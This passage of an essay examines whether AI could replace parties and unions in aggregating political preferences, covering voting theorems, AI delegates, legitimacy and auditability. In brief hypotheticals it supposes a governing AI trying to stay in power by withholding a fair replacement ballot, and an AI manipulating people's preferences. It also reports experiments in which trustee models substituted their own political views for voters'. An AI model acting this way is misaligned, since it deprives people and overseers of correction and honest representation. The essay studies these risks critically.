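### Preferences that perhaps shouldn't count

A perfect model of a citizen would include what she wants her neighbours to read, wear and believe. Sen showed why this causes trouble with an example in which two characters, Lewd and Prude, have a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* that at most one of them will read. Prude's first choice is for nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

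In Sen's example, if each man decides what he reads, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't. But both prefer that Prude read it instead of Lewd. An AI that satisfied this shared preference would make Prude read a book he doesn't want to read. Sen proved that no rule can accept all possible preferences, avoid cycles, always respect unanimous wishes and give at least two people a protected choice of their own. Elections seldom raise this problem because people don't vote on one another's reading. An AI that had a complete model of everyone's preferences would have to decide which ones to ignore.

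Preference rankings can also leave out how well off people are. If the government takes money from Peter and gives it to Paul, Paul approves and Peter objects, whether Peter is rich and Paul is poor or the reverse. A rule that considered only their rankings would have to treat both cases alike.

### Strategic voting

Elections have another problem that direct modelling might avoid, which is that voters can sometimes do better by lying. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that this affects almost every voting rule. Consider rules that take people's rankings and always select exactly one winner. According to their theorem, no such rule can do all of the following:

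- accept every possible combination of rankings;
- allow at least three options to win, depending on the rankings;
- avoid having a dictator;
- ensure that nobody can ever get a winner she prefers by submitting a false ranking.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an example of how a voter can gain by lying under the Borda count. With four options, a voter's ranking gives four points to her first choice, three to her second, two to her third and one to her last. Suppose fifteen people are choosing between a library, a pool, a park and a car park. If everyone is honest, the park wins with 52 points to the pool's 51. One voter's true order is library, pool, park, car park. If she moves the pool to the top and the park to the bottom, the pool wins with 52 points to the park's 51, and she gets her second choice instead of her third.

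The theorem applies to rankings that people submit. If the AI reads this voter's true preferences without asking her, she can't misreport them, and the park wins, as it should under the Borda count. This is an advantage over elections, and over organizations that overstate their members' demands so they have something to concede.

It lasts only while people can't influence what the AI reads. Gibbard's own result also covered procedures in which people do something other than rank options. So if an AI infers preferences from behaviour, people have reason to adjust it, like the residents who might borrow extra books to get a library. They might even change what they want. If strong preferences carry more weight, campaigners will benefit from making their supporters care more, and even an AI that read preferences perfectly would count those stronger feelings, because they would be sincere. An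 AI that ignored organizations could therefore still give people a reason to form them.

### Writing new options

In most of these examples, somebody has already listed the options. Language models can now help write them, as parties do when they draft a programme.

In a 2023 paper, Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues introduced a method they call generative social choice. They use a language model to predict how much a person would agree with a statement and to write statements that a given group would agree with. An algorithm from voting theory then uses the model's answers to build a short list of statements. If 100 people are to have five statements, each statement represents 20 of them. The method aims to prevent cases where 20 people all strongly support a statement missing from the list and none of them supports their assigned statement as strongly. Fish and colleagues proved that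 it succeeds if the language model performs both tasks perfectly, which would be roughly possible with a perfect model of each person. In a trial on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, most of the 100 participants felt that the five statements represented them well.

This comes close to what parties do when they reduce many opinions to a few positions, but without a party. The researchers still had to decide that the list should be proportional and have five statements. And a government that received five conflicting statements about pensions would still have to choose a pension policy.

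The Habermas Machine, a DeepMind system, drafts a single statement of a group's position. It predicts how each participant would rank the candidate drafts, then combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares drafts in pairs and can still pick a winner when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In tests that Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues published in 2024, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their opinions moved closer together after they used it. Most of the groups had about five people, and the language models were much weaker than current ones.

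People can also agree on a statement while conceding very little. Ana, Ben and Carla might all endorse a paragraph about making the building comfortable for everyone and still disagree about the lift.

### AI representatives for absent voters

AI could also vote on behalf of people who would otherwise stay at home. Its predictions of their votes would contain errors, and how much damage those errors did would depend partly on the voting rule.

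*Generative AI voting* (2026) tested this by simulating more than 50,000 voters with language models across 363 real elections. The models were less consistent on complex ballots, where voters express preferences among several options, than in simple majority elections. They therefore did worse where ballots collect more information, which is a problem for anyone who hopes AI will replace the ballot with something richer. A counting method called equal shares produced fairer outcomes for human voters and fairer representation by AI, especially for people who were likely to abstain.

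Cities can use equal shares when residents vote on how to spend a budget. Suppose ten voters have €100,000. Six of them want a €90,000 plaza, five of those six also want a €45,000 playground, and the other four want a €35,000 footpath. If the city funds the most popular project first, the plaza leaves too little money for the footpath, and its four supporters get nothing. Under equal shares, each voter controls €10,000, and a project wins only if its supporters can pay for it together. The plaza's supporters have only €60,000, so it loses. The playground's supporters have €50,000 and the footpath's have €40,000, so both projects win and nine of the ten voters get something they want.

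Errors may matter less under this method because a mistake about a few voters might remove one project without affecting the others, whereas the same mistake can change the whole result when one option takes everything. Pournaras (2025), in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*, also reports that equal shares is more resilient to AI bias, but this appears to be the same research and not a second test. The finding is more relevant to AI systems that people might use before superintelligence, because perfect models would make no errors.

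### Bargaining among AI delegates

A society could let each person's AI delegate negotiate instead of applying a rule to everyone's preferences. The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to such negotiations in 1950. For each option, he multiplied together the amounts each person would gain compared with having no agreement. The best deal is the one with the largest product. If everyone gets 0 without a deal, the products are 0 for the gym, 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 for the solar panels and 0 for the lift, so the delegates agree on the solar panels.

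Nash's method avoids the problem of comparing people, because doubling all Carla's numbers would double every product and leave the winner the same. But the result depends on what happens if the talks fail. Suppose Carla would then have to move out, which would leave her 4 points worse off than she is now, while the others would still be at 0. The product for the gym becomes 10 × 10 × 4 = 400, and for the solar panels 6 × 6 × 10 = 360. The gym wins, and Carla accepts a deal that gives her nothing because she would be worse off if the talks failed. Her delegate has less to bargain with than the other two, even if all three are equally skilled.

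Nash's solution also requires everyone to agree, and with millions of delegates, one could hold up a deal to extract concessions. A legislature of delegates would probably decide by majority instead, but then it might never settle. Suppose delegates for Ana, Ben and Carla are dividing €90, and any two can decide. Ana's and Ben's delegates agree to take €45 each. Carla's delegate then offers Ana's €50 and keeps €40. Ben's delegate responds by offering Carla's an even split, which leaves Ana with nothing. Whatever division they reach, two of them could do better by leaving out the third, and more intelligent delegates would find that offer sooner.

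AI delegates would also be better at strategic voting. Human voters often lack the information to work out which false ranking would help them, and under some voting rules the calculation is too hard to be practical. An AI delegate with good models of the other voters might do it easily.

### Deep democracy

Some people who work on aligning AI with human values have proposed a goal they call deep democracy. They want powerful AI to respond to everything each person values and how much they value it. Majority rule can leave 1% of the population with nothing, even on the issue they care about most. A deeply democratic system would look for a compromise that gave them something. Supporters suggest that Nash bargaining or quadratic voting might achieve this. In quadratic voting, people have a budget of credits and spend one to cast one vote on an issue, four to cast two, and nine to cast three.

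Proponents argue that most people should prefer this proposal to the alternatives, since few can expect to control a superintelligence themselves and many would suffer if someone else did. Critics reply that the proposal sounds attractive partly because it is vague. Anyone who builds such a system has to specify whose preferences count and what happens if people don't agree, and those who are content with the result of not agreeing get extra bargaining power. It is also unclear why someone who controlled a superintelligence would adopt the proposal.

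One critic suggested that trade already takes account of how much people want things. If a point were worth the same amount of money to each neighbour, Carla could pay Ana 10 and Ben 11 to choose the lift. Ana and Ben would each end up with 11 and Carla with 9, so all three would be better off than with the gym or the solar panels. An AI could find many such deals that people now miss. But if Carla has no money, she can't pay the others to choose the lift, however badly she needs it.

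Economists' standard answer to that objection is the second welfare theorem. An outcome is efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing. The theorem shows that, under certain conditions, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, argues that these conditions would be harder to meet in an economy with superintelligent AI. For instance, some rights may have no monetary equivalent, and an AI might change people's preferences to make a deal. If it persuaded Ben that he had never really wanted a gym, he would be satisfied with the lift, but only because the AI had changed what he wanted. Redistribution also requires someone to decide who should have how much, which is one of the main subjects of political demands.

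Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the goal of one powerful system maximizing humanity's combined preferences. In their view, combined preferences may not reflect what is good for people or morally acceptable, the calculation is intractable, and people would have reason to misreport what they want. They also think people construct their preferences from reasons and values that may not be comparable on one scale. Carla might not be able to say how many points her independence is worth, because she has never thought of it as something to trade for lower bills.

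They instead propose many AI systems, each following standards negotiated for its particular role by the people it affects. An AI that allocated hospital beds wouldn't need to have the same goal as one that planned bus routes. A superintelligence might overcome some of the practical objections, particularly if it didn't rely on people to report their preferences. But the case for many systems doesn't depend on those objections, because people can want different things from a hospital and a bus company. Millions of patients can't all negotiate a hospital's standards, however. They would need delegates or associations to speak for them, and these would in turn have to combine the patients' differing demands.

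### What organizations do about the problem

Arrow's theorem applies to a trade union as much as to a state. Suppose a third of the members rank pay first, pensions second and safety third, another third rank pensions first, safety second and pay third, and the rest rank safety first, pay second and pensions third. Two-thirds of the members then prefer pay to pensions, two-thirds prefer pensions to safety, and two-thirds prefer safety to pay. Because these rankings contain no overall favourite, the union's leaders have no better way than an AI would of discovering what the members want overall.

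A bargaining committee usually settles the matter by negotiating one package and asking members to accept or reject it. With only two options there can be no cycle, and in 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only method that treats voters equally, treats both options equally and responds properly when someone changes her vote. But the committee controls the agenda, because it chooses the package. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that when policies differ on more than one issue and none of them can beat all the others, someone who controls the order of votes can typically lead honest voters to almost any result under majority rule.

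Organizations also compromise by giving several parties a veto. In some countries, for example, governments, employers and unions have negotiated wages together, and each could block a deal. Gibbard found that if Arrow's conditions are relaxed slightly, so that society's ties need not be consistent, the rules that become possible work in nearly the same way. A certain group can decide any question when its members all agree, and each member can block a strict decision against her wishes. This gets around Arrow's theorem but leaves everyone outside the group with little say.

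Organizations may do more than settle the problem if they change how people see the options. Suppose three people favour tax rates of 20%, 30% and 45%, and each dislikes a rate more the further it is from her favourite. The middle rate, 30%, beats any alternative by majority vote. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority preferences can't form a cycle when an odd number of voters judge all the options on one scale in this way. Parties that present politics as a contest between left and right may encourage people to judge options on a single scale. Experiments with deliberative polls suggest that discussion can have a similar effect, although the evidence is limited. Those polls don't involve parties, so an AI that arranged discussions might achieve as much as a party.

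Putting every issue on a single scale also discards much of what people think, as critics say ballots do. Some of the detail a superintelligence could recover may make collective decisions harder.

Premise 4 therefore wrongly treats aggregation as pure computation, but this doesn't show that a superintelligence would need parties or unions. It could set agendas and look for compromises too, and might find better ones. But its models couldn't give it a reason to prefer one aggregation rule to another.

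### Choosing the rule in advance

Citizens could choose the rule in a constitution or a referendum and leave the AI to apply it. But a vote on rules works badly if people already know what each rule will produce. Ana and Ben would vote for majority comparison because it would get them a gym, and Carla would lose that vote just as she would lose a vote on the lift.

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that people can agree more easily on rules that will govern many future decisions, because they can't foresee which side they will be on. A superintelligence could remove this uncertainty by telling every citizen how the next fifty decisions would turn out under each rule, which would give them much more reason to vote for their own advantage. It would be better to choose the rule before asking the AI for forecasts.

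Imagining that people don't know who they will be doesn't identify a single best rule either. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1953 that people should imagine having an equal chance of being anyone. Someone who might turn out to be Ana, Ben or Carla would expect an average of 10.3 points from the lift, 6.7 from the gym and 6 from the solar panels, so she would choose the lift. The philosopher John Rawls also asked what people would choose if they didn't know their place in society, but concluded that they should protect the worst-off, which favours the solar panels.

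People can still form opinions about rules they have some experience with. In 2023 the Swiss city of Aarau let residents decide how to spend 50,000 francs. Each voter divided ten points among at least three of 33 projects, and the city counted the votes using the method of equal shares. Pournaras reports that participants preferred such methods to majority counting and thought them fairer, even when their own projects lost. But only 1,703 of about 14,310 eligible residents voted, 808 people answered the survey afterwards, and Pournaras is a strong advocate of the method.

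In 1986 a royal commission recommended that New Zealand adopt proportional representation, and a coalition of campaigners kept up pressure for a vote on it. In 1992 voters compared four alternatives to the existing electoral system, and in 1993 they adopted the most popular one by 54% to 46%. An AI could have drafted those alternatives and explained them to each voter without the campaigners. But politicians who had won under the old system might have had less reason to hold the vote if the campaigners had not pressed for it. New Zealanders voted again in 2011, after five elections under the new rules, and kept them by 58% to 42%.

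## Whether accurate prediction amounts to legitimate representation

Suppose a country has agreed on a voting rule, and an AI knows exactly how each citizen will vote next Sunday. The AI would learn nothing new from the election. It could cancel the election, apply the rule to its predictions and name the right winner.

Many people would object, including some whose candidate had won. Their complaint would be about legitimacy, which can be normative or perceived. A decision-maker has normative legitimacy if it has the right to decide for others, and perceived legitimacy if people believe it has that right. A popular general who seizes power may have perceived legitimacy without any right to rule, and a fair court may keep its right to decide cases even if everyone distrusts it.

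### A vote cast without asking

Marta intends to vote for the Green candidate. An AI predicts this correctly and casts her vote without asking her. The result is the same as if she had voted herself, so it is not obvious what she has lost.

Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) helps to identify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes the book as a common starting point. Pitkin defined representing as making someone "present again" and distinguished several meanings of the term, four of which apply to Marta.

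| | What it requires | Marta's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | She gave the representative its position | Missing |
| Accountability | She can demand an explanation or punish it | Missing |
| Resemblance | It is like her in relevant ways | Present in its opinions, though it won't live with the result |
| Acting for her | It advances her interests and responds to her wishes | Partly present |

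Acting for someone is the hardest of these to judge. Pitkin thought a representative must promote the interests of people who are themselves "capable of action and judgment" and whose wishes could make a difference. The AI has done what Marta wanted, but she can't affect what it does. If she meets the Green candidate on Saturday and dislikes him, she can only hope the AI predicted that.

Prediction is easier to defend in medicine, where some patients can't be asked what they want. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) discusses a proposal by Annette Rid and David Wendler to use population data to infer which treatment an incapacitated patient would choose. If the patient is unconscious, a good prediction may be the closest anyone can get to her consent. But a doctor who relied on the same prediction to operate on a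 conscious patient without asking would wrong her, even if she would have agreed. The same objection applies to the AI, because it could have asked Marta.

If an AI cast every vote, the winning candidate would also have a weaker claim to office. Voters authorize legislators by electing them, and she could say only that the people would have elected her.

Many existing representatives lack authorization too. Nobody elects the head of an environmental charity to speak for everyone who breathes polluted air. The philosopher Wendy Salkin calls such people informal representatives and argues that they acquire the role when an audience treats them as speaking for a group. A minister who asked an AI what nurses want and relied on its answer would give the AI that role, and the nurses might never know. Salkin doesn't count this as authorization, because the nurses have not granted it, so the AI would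 be no worse than the charity's head in this respect. But if some nurses publicly disagreed with the AI, the minister might trust it over them because of its record of accuracy.

Jane Mansbridge's work suggests a better defence of the AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she contrasts controlling a representative through the threat of punishment with selecting one who already wants what you want. An AI that shared Marta's aims would be an extreme case of the second, and she would have little need to threaten it. But somebody would still have to select it, and Mansbridge expects even a well-chosen representative to explain its reasons, sometimes in a conversation where both sides ask questions.

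### Following wishes or judging interests

If the AI had concluded that the Green candidate's policies would harm Marta and had voted for someone else, it would have acted as what political theorists call a trustee. Trustees follow their own judgment of what is best, while delegates follow the wishes that people express. Edmund Burke defended trustees in a speech to the electors of Bristol in 1774, telling them that a representative who sacrificed his judgment to their opinion would betray them. But the electors could still vote him out. His independence made him unpopular in Bristol, and he withdrew from the election there in 1780 because he expected to lose. An AI trustee that nobody could dismiss would have the same independence without the risk of losing its position.

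Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested language models in both roles. They had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters, then used four models to decide how each would vote on various policies. A model acting as a delegate simply predicted the person's vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how good a yes vote and a no vote would be for that person. In one version it gave a score for each of the next six five-year periods, and the researchers combined the scores with this formula:

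*U* = *u*₀ + *αu*₁ + *α*²*u*₂ + *α*³*u*₃ + *α*⁴*u*₄ + *α*⁵*u*₅

Here *u*₀ is the score for the first five years, *u*₁ is the score for the next five, and so on. The number *α*, from 0 to 1, sets how much the future counts. The trustee votes for the option with the higher total.

For example, a fuel tax might pay for better trains. One voter's scores over six periods might be 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 with the tax, and 60, 55, 50, 45, 40 and 35 without it. If every period counts equally, the tax wins by 330 to 285. If each period counts half as much as the one before, the tax loses by about 77 to 109. The researchers choose *α*, which sets these weights, so they can reverse the vote without learning anything new about the voter.

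Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own position on every policy, with no voter in the prompt. They measured how often the votes matched that position on contested subjects such as immigration and the minimum wage.

| Simulated voters | Delegate | Trustee that favours the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Incomes under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
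| Incomes over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

All four models moved towards their own positions when they acted as trustees. GPT-4o moved furthest, from 63% agreement to 83%. Since the models' positions were mostly liberal, they changed the most votes when representing Republicans.

The trustees also tended to move towards expert opinion on five subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and climate change. Average support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues see this as a possible benefit of trustees. But the models' own positions matched expert opinion on all five subjects, so the experiment can't show whether the trustees were following the evidence or their own opinions. The voters were also fictional, so nobody could ask them whether the trustee had served them well.

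A superintelligence might judge people's interests far better than these old models. A Republican farmer might accept, after hearing its reasons, that she had been voting against her own interests. She would still have good grounds to insist on hearing those reasons first and being free to reject them.

One compromise would be to use delegates for some questions and trustees for others. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, a 2021 paper, suggests a possible dividing line. Public preferences, if formed with as little bias as possible, would have an important role where philosophers reasonably disagree, but they would not override robust agreement across different ethical perspectives. Somebody would still have to decide which questions fall on each side, and an AI that did this itself could become a trustee whenever it was confident enough.

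### A right to take part

Perhaps people have a right to take part in decisions that affect them, however well someone else could predict their views. Trivedi and colleagues think correct predictions wouldn't make an AI's decisions legitimate. In their view, people in an open society must have recognized procedures for contributing what they know to important decisions, contesting the outcome and demanding a justification.

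The same thought explains why a court should hear even a guilty defendant. One reason is that the court might be wrong, and a hearing could reveal something it didn't know. Another is that the court owes the defendant a chance to answer the charge and an explanation of the verdict. If the AI already knew everything the hearing could reveal, the first reason would weaken but the second would remain. An AI could give every citizen a chance to respond and an explanation individually, so the second reason alone doesn't require a union or a party.

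Trivedi and colleagues also object that any goal an AI pursues will favour some values over others. If it maximizes economic growth, for example, it has already decided against people who would prefer more leisure. Democracies deliberately leave such questions open. An AI can also make predictions on this scale only by combining information that people shared in separate settings. A patient may tell her doctor that she drinks and tell her union that she is looking for another job, without wanting either fact to affect her tax rate. This objection applies directly to individual models and holds even if the AI makes no mistakes.

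In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman asks how well philosophers' defences of democracy would hold up if an AI could govern better than people do. He imagines an "algocrat" that has read everything in digital form, knows what citizens want, and overrules them when it judges that justice requires it.

Lechterman thinks the algocrat defeats the case for democracy if democracy is valuable only because it produces good results. Anyone who consistently valued democracy only for its results would be morally obliged to hand power to the AI once it was reliable and safe from manipulation.

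Other philosophers value democracy because unequal power treats some people as wiser or worthier than others. Lechterman doubts that this defence would hold against the algocrat either. Unlike a king, the algocrat wouldn't live among people or claim social privileges, and nobody would have to pretend that it was their equal in intelligence. This argument seems persuasive only if no human controls the AI. If a company could change the algocrat's instructions, its directors would have the kind of power over their fellow citizens that egalitarians object to.

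Lechterman then considers the view that democracy lets people see their society as something they have made. Under an algocrat, good laws would not come from the citizens' own actions, and citizens might feel alienated from them. He is unsure how much this matters, because many people might happily give up that sense of authorship in return for much less injustice.

Ordinary voting gives people little authorship of the law. Marta is one of millions of voters and would hardly recognize the tax code as her own work. A tenant who spent two years campaigning with her neighbours for a rent law could more reasonably say she helped make it. So if authorship is what makes democracy valuable, organizations may provide more of it than ballots do. This gives the AI a reason to want organizations only if it cares about people governing themselves as well as being governed well.

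### Arguments for democracy that better AI weakens or strengthens

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib ask whether each of five arguments for democracy would still hold in a far future with transformative AI.

Some think better technology weakens one argument for consulting voters, which is that they collectively make good judgments. If each voter independently has a 60% chance of picking the better of two policies, a majority of three voters will be right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. A single AI that was right 99.9% of the time would gain very little from consulting voters.

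Another argument is that democracy gives leaders a reason to provide things that benefit everyone. A leader with €1 million to spend who needs only 100 supporters can give each of them €10,000. If she needs 500,000 supporters, she can give each only €2, and she would do better to build a park worth €20 to every resident. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason for this to change as long as leaders still need voters to keep power.

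Democracy can also make promises believable. When the poor threaten to revolt, the rich may promise to share their wealth, but the poor expect them to break the promise once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote is harder to reverse. This argument depends on revolt remaining possible, which Goldstein and Salib say is hard to predict. New technology could help governments detect rebels, but it could also give ordinary people more powerful weapons.

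They expect the two remaining arguments to become stronger. The first is that democracy corrects errors. Voters can notice that things are going badly and remove the government without bloodshed, even if they don't know the best economic policy. The losers accept the result because they expect chances to win later. Correcting errors becomes more valuable if the future is harder to foresee and bad rulers could stay in power much longer. The second argument is that voting, legislatures and rights help people with different values to compromise. If the future contains enhanced humans and many kinds of AI, there may be more to disagree about.

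If an AI misunderstood what people wanted, they would need a way to replace it that didn't depend on its agreement. A defender of direct modelling might reply that a superintelligence would make few errors. Goldstein and Salib answer a similar point about economic planning by saying that people can't base policy on the assumption of a perfect AI, which seems right for anyone choosing institutions in advance.

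### Whether people would accept decisions by AI

An AI that didn't care whether it had a right to rule might still need people to believe it did. Trivedi and colleagues point out that a system for coordinating people works only while they accept it. Once they see it as illegitimate, they resist it, find ways around it or withdraw. If an AI rationed water fairly during a drought but households thought it had no right to decide, they could drill private wells until the rationing no longer limited their use. How far this constrains an AI depends on how much it needs people's cooperation.

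Public support for AI legislators varies widely by country. In 2021, researchers at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some legislators with AI. Lechterman reports that 51% of Europeans supported the idea, along with more than 75% of respondents in China, 40% in the United States and 31% in Britain. The samples averaged only about 250 people per country, so small differences between countries mean little. The survey also asked about replacing only some legislators, which is very different from letting an AI decide alone.

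In a 2020 experiment in Germany, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people to judge political decisions in the European Union made by politicians, by an AI, or by both together. Participants thought citizens had the most say when politicians decided alone. They rated the process and results about as highly when politicians worked with an AI as when politicians decided alone, but tended to see an AI deciding alone as illegitimate. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2024 survey in Portugal in which transparency and strong regulation mattered most for building trust in government AI.

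The IE University survey and the German experiment predate ChatGPT, and participants were responding to hypothetical systems. They might become more accepting after an AI had made good decisions for years, or less accepting after an AI decision closed their local hospital.

People who get their way have little reason to question a procedure, so a better test of legitimacy is whether the losers accept it. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviews people about their experience of a policy issue. An interactive display then shows predicted support for policies alongside what those people said. In a randomized experiment, all 181 participants encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who used the display saw the decisions as more legitimate, had more trust and understood other people's perspectives better.

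An AI might therefore win some acceptance without a party or union to explain its decisions. Someone who wants lower parking charges may take defeat better after hearing from a wheelchair user who can't get past parked cars. But although the display changed how participants felt about losing, it gave them no more power over the result. A ruler could use something similar to make people content with decisions he had no right to make, so the display's success is evidence only of perceived legitimacy.

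The German results favour a more modest use of AI, advising people who remain responsible for the decision. In *AI preference prediction and policy making*, Lim and Savulescu (2026) distinguish between using AI as a source of knowledge and using it as part of the decision procedure. They also separate predictions about groups from predictions about individuals, and predictions of what people prefer from inferences about their values. They think AI can help policymakers look for likely objections, check their beliefs about what the public would accept and justify proposals. They consider the worries about this legitimate but think policymakers can reduce or avoid them by using AI as the paper proposes.

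For example, a minister might learn from an AI that most people over 60 would reject her pension reform because they fear losing their homes. She could change the reform, or defend it in parliament and risk her job. The prediction would replace some of what a pensioners' association now tells her, but she would still make the decision. A law that automatically enacted any reform with 55% predicted support would be closer to Marta's case, because the prediction would replace the vote.

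### Getting consent without organizations

The AI could also ask people for the authority it lacks. Citizens might vote to let it allocate the health budget for four years, and then vote again on whether to continue. Those who voted against it would be in much the same position as the losers of any other referendum. This arrangement doesn't require a political party, provided people can really withdraw their consent when the four years end.

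Direct voting would leave even more decisions to citizens. The AI could explain each proposal and count the votes, which would avoid most of the objections to predicting them. Lechterman warns that direct democracy might favour people with more education, free time or motivation, although an AI that explained things well could narrow the gap. Citizens would also need a way to put their own proposals on the ballot. In Switzerland, anyone who wants to change the constitution has 18 months to collect 100,000 signatures. Parties and interest groups organize much of this work, but an AI could find that many supporters within hours.

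A citizens' assembly can decide without elections or parties because its members are chosen by lottery. In 2016 Ireland convened an assembly of 99 randomly selected citizens and a judge to consider several questions, including abortion. It recommended liberalizing the law, and in 2018 about 66% of voters approved the constitutional change this required. Organizations were still involved, however. Advocacy groups from both sides addressed the assembly, elected politicians called the referendum, and coalitions of organizations campaigned on it.

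AI delegates come closest to fixing the problems with the uncast vote. Marta could authorize one, read its reasons, overrule it and dismiss it. It would then meet all four of Pitkin's requirements at least as well as most human representatives do.

These delegates would need safeguards. Marta's right to overrule her delegate would do little to protect her if she never checked what it did. Few of the people whose agents debated for them on the HABERMOLT website ever corrected an opinion. Goldstein and Salib warn that easily copied AI voters could break a democratic system, so someone would have to ensure that each person had only one. But neither problem is a reason to think Marta needs a party to authorize her delegate.

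The reply therefore rebuts the claim that only intermediary organizations can make a decision legitimate. It is a weaker defence of a society that has lost such organizations, because people there may not be free to give or refuse consent.

### Freedom to associate

Governments tried to do without intermediaries long before AI. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that the general will emerges best when citizens form their own opinions and no associations stand between them and the state. If associations did exist, he thought there should be many, so that none could dominate.

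In June 1791, after carpenters in Paris organized for higher wages, the French National Assembly banned workers and employers from forming associations to defend their common interests. Isaac Le Chapelier, who proposed the law, argued that the only legitimate interests were now those of each individual and the general interest. Each worker was to negotiate his own wages with his employer. France did not fully legalize trade unions until 1884.

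One obvious fault in this plan is that Le Chapelier's government had no means of learning what each carpenter wanted. A superintelligence could know this and perhaps set a fair wage. But the law also wronged the carpenters by forbidding them to meet and act together, and it would have wronged them in this way however well the government understood them. People have a right to associate even for purposes the government considers pointless, including repeating demands it already knows.

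An AI that aimed to govern legitimately would therefore have to permit organizations even if it didn't need them. If nobody wanted to join a union, the AI would have no duty to create one. But people who were free to form organizations probably would, if only because they disliked some of the AI's decisions. The AI would then have to decide how to treat organizations that claimed to speak for them.

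### Organized opposition

Consent also means little if people have no alternative to the current decision-maker. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way describe governments that hold regular elections without massive fraud but spend state resources on their own campaigns, harass opponents and keep them out of the media. Voters there can formally refuse consent, but they have trouble finding anyone able to take over.

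AI delegates wouldn't automatically unite a majority that opposes the current system but disagrees about what should replace it. Suppose 55% of citizens want to end an AI's control of housing policy. A third of them would return it to the ministry, a third would give it to city councils, and the rest would prefer an AI from another developer. If all the options appear on one ballot, each alternative gets about 18%, and the current AI stays in charge with 45%. Each unhappy citizen could dismiss her own delegate, but the system would continue and she would no longer have a say in it.

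A better ballot would let people vote first on whether to replace the AI and then on what should replace it, much as New Zealand's 1992 referendum separated whether to change the electoral system from which system to choose. An AI that served the public might suggest this ballot itself. If the AI were instead trying to stay in power, it would not, and the 55% would need some way to agree to demand a fair vote and keep pressing for it.

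Criticism generated by the governing AI itself would be a poor safeguard because the government could switch it off, even though the AI could probably criticize its own housing policy more sharply than any politician. Communist East Germany had several legal parties besides the ruling one, including a Christian Democratic party, and for decades they supported the government on almost everything. An AI critic that answered to dissatisfied citizens would be more useful, but they would have to choose its developer, pay for it and decide what it should argue for, which they could hardly do without some kind of organization.

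Opposition also involves advocacy, not just reporting that people disagree. The political theorist Nadia Urbinati argues that representatives' main job is to disagree on their constituents' behalf rather than to aggregate interests. She thinks a representative needs both a passionate attachment to the constituents' cause and some independence of judgment. An AI could combine everyone's views on housing into a compromise and still leave the losing side with no one to keep arguing for its position.

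Temporary campaigns can do some of this work, and today's parties may not be the best bodies for it. But the people who lost the vote on housing policy may have to wait four years for another. In the meantime they would need to keep their supporters together, develop a policy that both the ministry and the councils could accept, and find people ready to run the housing system if they won.

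## Who could verify that demands were read correctly

People who lose a vote on an AI's housing policy may have lost because most citizens disagree with them, or because the AI misread what citizens want. Losing to a real majority is easier to accept, but someone who sees only the result can't tell whether there was one. She needs verification, which means that someone other than the AI or its operator checks whether the AI read and combined demands as it claims. There are four things to check:

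1. The AI modelled each person correctly.
2. It counted everybody once and invented nobody.
3. It applied the aggregation rule it had announced.
4. It did not first shape the demands that it then satisfied.

### What one person can check alone

Marta can check the AI's model of her if the AI shows it to her, and this is easier if the AI relies on what she has told it. Hall (2026), in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, recommends that an AI giving voting advice take the user's values "as declared, not inferred". Marta would recognize an opinion she had written down, but a score inferred from ten years of her shopping would mean little to her. Even if the AI's model of her is perfect, the AI may have misread half her neighbours.

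She could also find her name on a published list of the people the AI counted. But she wouldn't notice if the list left out a stranger or included 10,000 people who don't exist.

One person usually can't tell whether the AI applied the right rule, because that depends on information about other people. In *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms*, Grigoryan and Möller (2023) study this problem in settings such as school admissions, where applicants know their own preferences and results but not those of other applicants. They ask how many applicants would have to pool their information to prove that the authority had departed from its announced rule.

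Under some rules, two people are enough to prove a mistake. Under a rule called Immediate Acceptance, each school first considers the children who ranked it first, admits those with the highest priority and never withdraws an offer. If a school rejects Amir, who ranked it first, and admits Bea, who has lower priority, the two families can prove the mistake by comparing their letters.

Under another rule, Deferred Acceptance, schools accept children provisionally. A school can drop a child when one with higher priority applies, and the dropped child may then displace somebody at another school. Because one rejection can affect applicants across the city, some mistakes stay hidden unless every applicant shares her information. This can make Deferred Acceptance one of the hardest rules to audit, but many American cities have adopted it, perhaps because it gives parents no reason to misreport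 their preferences.

In a majority vote between two options, the number of people needed to prove that the AI announced the wrong winner depends on the size of the electorate. If 1,001 people voted, a majority of 501 would have to organize and come forward to show that they had voted for the other option.

These problems have occurred in school admissions. Grigoryan and Möller cite an audit of Chicago elementary schools for 2016–17, in which nearly 6,900 of more than 18,200 admissions failed. Some principals didn't know the rules, and others knew them and broke them. In Boston in 2020, an administrative error prevented students from applying to the city's selective exam schools. A student's tutor, rather than the school system's internal audit, discovered the error.

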